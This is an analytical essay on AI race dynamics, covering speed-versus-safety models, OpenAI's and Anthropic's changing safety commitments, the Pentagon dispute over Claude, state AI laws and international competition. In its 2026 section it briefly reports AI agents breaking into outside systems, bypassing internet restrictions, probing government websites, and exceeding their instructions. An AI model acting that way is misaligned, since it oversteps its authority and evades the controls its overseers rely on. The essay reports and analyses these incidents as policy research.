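Suppose that dangerous AI needs 32 times today's computing power, and that the supply of chips doubles every year. Developers who begin now reach the dangerous level in five years. If they begin in four years instead, they have 16 times today's supply available, catch up within months and reach the dangerous level on the same date. In this case, starting early does not bring dangerous AI any sooner, and it gives safety researchers four more years with working systems.

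The main objection is that the supply of chips depends on the demand for them. Microsoft built more data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia increased production to fill them. If the early start makes supply double every eight months, dangerous AI arrives 20 months sooner.

| | Time until dangerous AI | Time to study working systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early start, supply unaffected | 5 years | 5 years |
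| Early start, supply grows faster | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| Late start | 5 years | 1 year |

In the second case, starting early still gives researchers more time with working systems, but it leaves everyone less time overall. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what safety requires. If the most serious problems appear only in very capable models, as Anthropic suspects, years without such models do little to help solve them. Laws, treaties and theoretical research can progress without these models, and they would lose 20 months of useful time. Starting late is also risky. If the dangerous level turned out to be lower than expected, four doublings within a few months could take a developer past it before the developer noticed.

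Critics also complain that anyone who wants to move quickly can use the argument. Altman sought money from the United Arab Emirates to greatly expand chip manufacturing, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to use up slack, because more factories allow AI to advance faster. Once developers are buying chips as fast as factories can make them, there is no slack left to use up. Chips became scarce soon after ChatGPT, so the argument is a better defence of training GPT-3 in 2020 than of anything OpenAI or Anthropic has done to speed up progress since.

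## Does a safety-focused developer stay careful under competition?

Anthropic kept Claude off the market in 2022, and two years later it released a model that took the lead from OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is now fighting a price war. Rivals who have seen this may doubt that any developer will stay cautious. That matters because a promise of restraint changes what rivals do only if they expect the developer to keep it.

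### Why rivals may not believe a promise

In the earlier race, two firms each divided a budget between speed and safety. Firm A gained by binding itself to spend only 25% of its budget on speed, because firm B then cut its own spending on speed from 33% of its budget to 31%. Now suppose A can't bind itself and only announces its plan. The table gives A's expected winnings from a prize of 100.

| | A keeps its promise | A breaks its promise |
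|---|---|---|
| **B believes A** | 23.2 | 23.9 |
| **B does not believe A** | 21.4 | 22.2 |

A does better by breaking its promise, whatever B believes. B can work this out, so it ignores the promise. If A keeps its promise anyway, it gets 21.4, less than the 22.2 it would have had without promising anything.

A safety-focused firm can escape this problem if it really cares about disasters. If A counted a disaster as a further loss of about 30, its best choice would be to spend a quarter of its budget on speed, and it would have no reason to cheat. But B would have to know that A cares this much and expect A to keep caring after it takes investors' money.

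The temptation to speed up is much larger in Gan's model. Suppose three laboratories pledge to keep to the pace a common rule would set, finishing in 69 months with a 6% risk of catastrophe. A laboratory that finished one month early would raise its expected payoff by about 2.75%, mostly through better odds of winning the commercial prize. The extra danger would lower its expected payoff by only about 0.08%.

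By Gan's formulas, a laboratory that spent 5% of its computing power on capability while the other two kept to the pledged 0.06% would finish in 33 months. Its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33% to 88%, and its expected payoff would rise by about 70%. The other two would each lose about half of their expected payoff, and the risk of catastrophe would rise to 19%. A laboratory that foresees this has little reason to keep the pledge.

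Unlike Gan's laboratories, real developers can respond when a rival breaks its word, if they find out in time. A promise is therefore easier to believe if outsiders can check it and the developer would lose something by breaking it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each made a promise that would have required a large sacrifice to keep.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

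A promise like this could greatly reduce the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the earlier example, the leader had a capability of 1.0 and its rivals had 0.9 and 0.6, which left a lead of 0.1 and a risk of 80%. If the team at 0.9 stopped competing, the lead would grow to 0.4 and the risk would fall to 20%, even if that team didn't help the leader.

However, OpenAI kept the right to judge which projects were safety-conscious and how close they were to AGI. Its founders had distrusted Google DeepMind, so the promise might never have applied to the rival they thought most likely to win. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it believed advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

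In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Another was a cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI had introduced in 2019 when its nonprofit set up a company to raise money. The cap limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in.

Limiting the commercial prize can slow a race. In Gan's model, cutting the prize to a third of its size would reduce the share of computing power that the three laboratories use for capability from 50% to 8%, and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. A profit cap as high as OpenAI's, which applied to only one company, would have had a much smaller effect.

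The nonprofit also controlled the company, and in November 2023 its board used that control to dismiss Altman. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but using it put the company at risk.

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on returns and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model.

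Much of the criticism concerned the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the word disappeared when OpenAI restructured. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compares the wording year by year and dates the deletion to the 2024 version. But the mission sentence in OpenAI's Charter never contained the word, and the current mission is almost identical to that sentence. Dropping the promise to assist a rival would matter more, because that promise committed OpenAI to do something.

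The promise does not appear in the five principles that Altman (2026) published in *Our principles* in April. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, but OpenAI (2026) said in a policy agenda that month that the five principles guide its work.

The remaining language is much vaguer. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not say what would trigger this, and he does not promise that OpenAI would stop competing. He promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but does not explain why he left out that commitment.

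A post on Altman's personal blog that month suggests a reason. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring. If he is right, uniting behind one leading project would create the danger he wants to avoid. OpenAI's founders had voiced a similar fear in 2017, so he did not invent it to justify the change. But the change also came when OpenAI had most to lose from the old promise, because by 2026 it had a serious rival, Anthropic, that scored higher on outside safety ratings.

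### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause development of its own models if it could not put the required safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote always allowed an exception. Anthropic broadened the exception and changed other requirements before it dropped the promise.

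| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Promised to pause without adequate safeguards, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one |
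| May 2025 | Stopped requiring its third level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause |

Anthropic relaxed the security requirement in May 2025, the same month it first put its third-level safeguards into force. The company explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, not from the few employees able to steal the model. That may be true, but a rival would also have noticed that the requirement became easier just as it fell due.

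Anthropic says the promise pushed it to develop classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It introduced these safeguards alone and considers the burden reasonable. It gave up the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected the burden to be much greater.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change mainly on the grounds that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

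It also came to think that no single company could implement some of the safeguards alone. The strictest security standard defined by RAND, an American research institute, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers this standard impossible to meet at present and thinks meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Williams and Freund add that such a policy gives a company a reason not to admit that it has crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to pause.

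In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. It has kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They disliked the new policy at first, but came to think that honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it would not keep.

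Anthropic's argument about falling behind is plausible, but it has no obvious limit. Its founders used the same reasoning to justify entering the race. As long as one rival is less careful, Anthropic can argue that keeping up is better for the world, however dangerous its own models become.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A careful developer can have good reasons to make its restraint depend on what others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm gives its rival a reason to slow down if it would respond to racing, but not if it would never race. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

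The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
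| All its relevant competitors can make such an argument | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| It is in a close race with a careless competitor | No delay, though it "would strongly consider" pausing |

In April 2026, Anthropic added the possibility of pausing in other situations. The quoted words come from the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which also clarified when a model counts as highly capable. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress was steady or slowing.

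The promises to delay may seldom apply even to highly capable models. By Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic held the lead for only 124 days between GPT-4's release and June 2026, and never by much. The promise that depends on competitors applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them are careful. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all four met it would be 41%. Anthropic has promised least for a close race with a careless competitor, which is the case that Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts to be most dangerous.

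Williams and Freund also notice that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. Under the old policy, it started with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters even if both policies depend on rivals in the same way. Two developers that each promise to be as strict as the other will stay strict if both start that way, but they can also both start lax and stay lax without breaking the promise. The conditional players that did well in the simulations and experiments all started safe.

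Critics conclude that Anthropic now behaves like an ordinary competitor. Firms that care only about profit may also hold back if they expect their rivals to, so a promise to be careful when everyone else is adds little. To add more, Anthropic would have to stay careful when a profit-seeking firm would not, or be willing to hold back before its rivals do.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the new policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but sees flexibility as its basic principle. Critics also say that at least two early investors came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not release models that pushed the frontier. Some employees have replied that avoiding such releases was a priority at the time and never a firm commitment. In either case, rivals cannot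 check a private assurance.

Anthropic has kept some commitments that don't depend on what rivals do, including those on its current safeguards and risk reports. Williams and Freund think it could have made others with little sacrifice, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. They also worry that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken theirs without becoming more open.

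### What the two companies did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, both companies had to decide how much work to stop after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins on 30 July. According to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

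OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering most training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributed the decision to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which too often exceeded its instructions.

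These pauses alone do not clearly show that the safety-focused company was more careful than its rival. OpenAI stopped more work and gave up a planned release, though it may also have had more to fix. Most of the pauses followed an accident, so they show that both companies respond to visible failures. They are weaker evidence of whether either would stop because of a danger that had not yet caused harm.

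The pauses are also a weak test of how much either company would sacrifice. They lasted only weeks, and both companies were holding back some of their work that summer, so neither had to hold back while its main rival continued at full speed.

Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model unusually skilled at cyberattacks, from general release when OpenAI released a similar one. This is better evidence of a difference, but Anthropic only limited who could use a dangerous ability and did not stop developing it. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more. The company also accepted a costly dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of Claude, although that concerned how a customer may use AI, not how fast to build it.

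In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for resident evaluators, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

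Anthropic committed only to accepting the evaluators. The slowdown Amodei wanted would apply to everyone, and in Gan's model even a purely commercial laboratory gains from such a rule. The model therefore predicts his rivals' support whether or not they share his concern for safety. His call was still useful, because firms that would all prefer to slow down need someone to propose it.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon did not answer the Associated Press's questions, and one person's judgement is not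 conclusive, but few people are as well placed to compare the two companies.

### Who can hold a company to its mission?

A developer's founders can try to protect its promises from competition by giving somebody else the power to enforce them. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. The law protects directors who choose safety over profit, but it also leaves them largely free to choose profit.

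Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. Anthropic says its latest funding round valued it at $965 billion, so 2% would be worth more than $19 billion. Once a company lists its shares, a holding worth $2 million is enough. A listing would therefore make such a lawsuit much easier to bring, although few shareholders are likely to complain that their company put profit before safety.

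Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust and the board must both approve any risk report that relies partly on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

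These powers have limits. The board must consult the trust when Anthropic changes its scaling policy but does not need its consent, so the trust could have blocked the February change only through the directors it elects. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic has not published its full agreement with investors, so outsiders can't be sure whether the trust's directors could dismiss the chief executive.

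The OpenAI Foundation has a clearer right to remove the company's directors. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so they would largely be supervising themselves. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has a financial conflict of interest, because its wealth depends on the value of its OpenAI shares. A long pause would reduce the money it has for charitable work, including the safety projects that Altman says it will support.

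A long pause costs investors money even if the company loses no customers. If Anthropic's investors value money a year from now at 10% less than money today, delaying everything the company expects to earn by six months would cost them about $50 billion. With a 20% risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the company, investors who cared only about their own money would accept that delay if it cut the risk to about 16% or lower. Someone who also counted the harm to everyone else would accept it for a much smaller reduction. A trust or foundation is most useful when a pause is worthwhile for the world but not for investors.

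Both companies are preparing to list their shares. Once they are listed, their share prices would react within minutes to the announcement of a pause, and employees who own shares would see what it cost them. In 2023, OpenAI's directors said they had dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with them. Anthropic now has to brief its trust regularly on its plans and risks, so its trustees are less likely to be uninformed in the same way. But the briefings would not help the trustees if most of the staff threatened to leave, as OpenAI's did.

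## How do governments respond to a safety-focused developer?

A government can buy from a safety-focused developer, regulate it, and rely on it to compete with other countries. The American government has done all three with Anthropic, and in 2026 the government's role as a customer led to a bitter dispute.

### A customer that wanted no limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the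 Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told him that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would either label the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The judge later noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

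Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. A week later the Pentagon ordered its own staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August the California court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and struck down the wider bans. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a narrower exclusion by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person".

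The appeals court accepted that Anthropic meant well. But Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in military work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing.

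The Pentagon's supporters make a serious point about who should decide how an army fights, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. In Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic did not dispute that the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

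### What the refusal changed

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the published clauses relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. After a public backlash, Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted all lawful uses for classified work, and Google reportedly did so in April.

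On autonomous weapons, Anthropic's refusal seems mainly to have changed who supplies the Pentagon. On surveillance, it may also have led to slightly stricter terms, because OpenAI tightened its contract only after the dispute had made the terms a public issue. Outsiders cannot check whether the added wording prevents any surveillance.

One supplier's refusal rarely denies a government what it wants. If four suppliers could do the work and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only 6% of the time. The government can make that even less likely by punishing any supplier that refuses. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A rival willing to give up to $500 million to keep its own limits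 would turn down a $200 million contract, but it would give in if refusing also cost it $2 billion of other business.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeal, also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

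The punishment has not crippled Anthropic, however. It still earned more than OpenAI in the quarter after the ban, though a court had suspended the widest measures by then. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. The government was discussing using Mythos, the model that Anthropic had withheld from the public, even while defending the exclusion in court. A careful developer has more bargaining power when it has something its rivals can't supply, which gives it another reason to want to be at the frontier.

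### Helping to write the rules

Safety-focused developers have also tried to influence the laws that apply to all AI developers. California and New York have gone furthest in regulating frontier AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic often took different positions on the two states' bills.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for major changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed it | The governor vetoed it |
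| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Became law |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Criticised an early version, then welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version | Became law after the governor narrowed it |

SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic objected to letting the state punish developers for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred, and to creating a state agency for frontier models. Legislators dropped the agency and limited the state's power to enforce the bill before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

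California's SB 53, which replaced SB 1047, mainly requires openness. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, worried that the bill's fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's law.

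People who support safety-focused companies entering the race can argue that such companies make regulation possible. Legislators could point to Anthropic, a leading company that already followed similar rules and was growing quickly, when opponents told them that safety rules would cripple the industry. Without Anthropic, the industry would have been more united against the rules. Anthropic also gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a rival group that opposes state rules.

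Critics think Anthropic is shaping the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused it in October 2025 of "regulatory capture", in which companies use regulation to protect themselves from competition. SB 53 largely requires what Anthropic was already doing, so complying takes little extra work for Anthropic and more for its less careful rivals. Anthropic also most wanted to weaken the part of SB 1047 that could have forced it to change its behaviour before an accident.

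SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so Anthropic's support for it doesn't fit well with the accusation that the company wants to shut out small competitors. More plausibly, Anthropic prefers rules that require little of a company like itself. Fines under SB 53 are at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A self-interested company and a sincerely concerned one would both support a law of this kind, so a better test would be whether Anthropic supports a rule that would make it give up a release or a lead over competitors.

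### An accord on safety that leaves speed alone

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, gave the companies a chance to accept such a rule. The six companies promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, in addition to the internal controls and outside audits described earlier. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, even if it becomes law. Auditing a laboratory's safeguards doesn't reduce its reward for arriving early. Even if the audits led all three laboratories to increase their safety work to 25% of their computing power, the risk of catastrophe would remain at the 53.6% given earlier if they kept racing. Adding a common rule on speed would cut it to 4.1%.

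Even a modest speed limit does more than the extra safety spending. If the three laboratories kept safety at 5% but followed a rule that delayed them by no more than 12 months, the risk would fall from 75% to 47%. The advantage of controlling speed doesn't depend on such a high starting risk. When Gan instead sets the risk of a full-speed race at 25%, a common rule with no limit on delay reduces it to 3.8%.

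The model may understate the influence of auditors, because in it they can affect how much safety work a company does but can't stop anything. An auditor who finds a dangerous fault could persuade the board to postpone a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing because of its own safety tests, so such findings can stop a release. But the accord doesn't prevent a company that postpones a release from using the AI system internally and starting to train the next one.

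For safety-focused developers, the accord is a partial success. It spreads a practice that Anthropic proposed less than three weeks earlier, but omits the coordination on speed that Amodei called for in the same essay. Many people in Washington fear that any limit on American companies would let China take the lead.

### What states know about each other

A safety-focused developer can also change the race between countries by making its own country stronger and by revealing how strong that country is. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how knowledge of countries' strength affects two states racing to build a dangerous technology.

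Their model keeps Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions that a competitor's performance is its capability minus its safety, s, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But the state with the better performance no longer wins for certain. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2, and 73% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

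If two states are equally capable and know it, each chooses a safety of 2/(mη), or total safety if that figure is above 1, where η is enmity (e in earlier sections). A slight cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs. The cut also adds danger, but the state bears it only in the half of races that it wins. The gain and the added danger balance when safety is 2/(mη).

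The next table, calculated from the model's assumptions with an enmity of 0.9, gives the risk of disaster when both states know each other's capabilities.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Decisiveness of 2 | Decisiveness of 5 | Decisiveness of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 9% |

When a small lead matters a great deal, both states cut corners if they learn that they are level. If they learn that they are far apart, both are more careful, because the leader can take precautions and still stay ahead, while the other state has little hope of catching up. When luck mostly decides the winner, neither state gains much by taking risks.

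When states know only their own capability, a weak state takes risks even against a rival it could never catch, while a strong one stays fairly careful even if its rival is just behind, because neither knows how close the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public therefore reduces the average risk in less decisive races and raises it in very decisive ones. In their main example, the effect switches from reducing risk to raising it at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

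The Cold War suggests that accurate information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, however, spurred the United States on by revealing a close race in space that it had not been treating as urgent.

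These cases show that both reactions occur, but they don't test the model. They were chosen as illustrations, and nobody can measure how decisive those races were. Also, the main danger of the missile race was the missiles themselves, whereas the model is about accidents during development.

### When a careful laboratory strengthens its country

Suppose decisiveness is 10 and one country leads another by 0.5 in capability. The risk is then 53%. If a new laboratory adds 0.5 to the leader's capability, the lead doubles and the risk falls to 9%. If the same laboratory, with equally careful founders, instead appears in the country that is behind, the two countries draw level and the risk rises to 78%.

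The laboratory can undo the benefit by publishing its results. If it publishes everything and the other country gains just as much from its work, the lead stays at 0.5 and the risk at 53%. Gan found that sharing capability research would slow the race, but his model leaves out this effect because it has no foreign rivals. Publishing only test scores would reveal much less, though the other country could still learn how close the race is.

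The best policy on openness may therefore change over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and more decisive near the end. American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on nuclear fission at the start of the 1940s, and secrecy grew as a bomb came to seem achievable. By this reasoning, a laboratory that openly reports its models' abilities could calm rivals now but alarm them later, if they come to believe that a few months' lead will decide the race. Because that belief can be dangerous even if it is false, a company can make a race more dangerous by exaggerating how close it is to superintelligence.

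All these figures assume winner-only risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety matters, for example because both states run dangerous tests. Each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If enmity is 0.9, neither state knows anyone's capability, and the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, states that had been choosing less than total safety would reduce their safety by 45%. A national lead is worth less in such a race, because the leader's precautions can't make up for the other side's carelessness.

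### Must democracies lead?

Amodei has made the best-known case by a safety-focused developer for a national lead in AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies should build powerful AI quickly and limit its adversaries' access to advanced chips. Once it had a clear advantage, the coalition would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their cooperation. He fears that an authoritarian state with much better AI could dominate the world permanently. He also argues that a secure lead would give democracies time to make AI safe, as the model predicts when one side is far ahead.

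Emery-Xu and colleagues' results give this view some further support. They assume that democracies usually care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster, and find that a race is safer on average when the states in it care more. But they find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing a reckless autocracy than when racing another democracy, so it may lose some of its safety advantage by taking part.

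Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing as a strategy in their 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely because it leaves too little time for safety research and threatens nuclear stability, since a country that expects to be dominated has reason to act before it loses. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk.

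The dispute partly repeats the founders' argument about Google. If China would race at full speed whatever the United States did, an American sprint adds less danger and might put a more careful country ahead. But if China is responding to American efforts, a sprint encourages China to race and so helps create the competition used to justify it.

The United States and China clearly react to each other. American controls on chip exports, introduced in October 2022, gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and that July his administration named its AI strategy *Winning the Race*.

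It is less clear that China's government is racing to build superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services, although DeepSeek's founder says his company's goal is AGI. The American and Chinese governments have also agreed on at least one limit. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment required neither side to give up much, so it is weak evidence that they would accept limits on development.

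The Pentagon dispute raises a further problem for Amodei's case for a democratic lead, which assumes that democracies will restrain their own use of AI. In January 2026 he called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies. A month later, the US government tried to force Anthropic to drop its limits on using its AI for surveillance. Anthropic won part of its case in an independent court, which is less likely to happen in China. But the Pentagon could still buy from Anthropic's rivals, so a careful company cannot guarantee that the country it strengthens will use AI as it hopes.

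Even a well-intentioned country would find it hard to turn its lead into safety. The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but the American lead belongs to several companies racing one another. That lead over China averages seven months. If Anthropic alone spent those months on safety, OpenAI or Google could overtake it long before a Chinese developer did. To use the time, the United States would need a rule that applied to all its developers. Even then, seven months is less than the 12-month delay that still leaves a 47% risk of catastrophe in Gan's model.

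## Would a publicly funded developer make the race safer?

A government that doubts private companies will use a lead to improve safety could build its own laboratory. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments but not all. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a public project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer path to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

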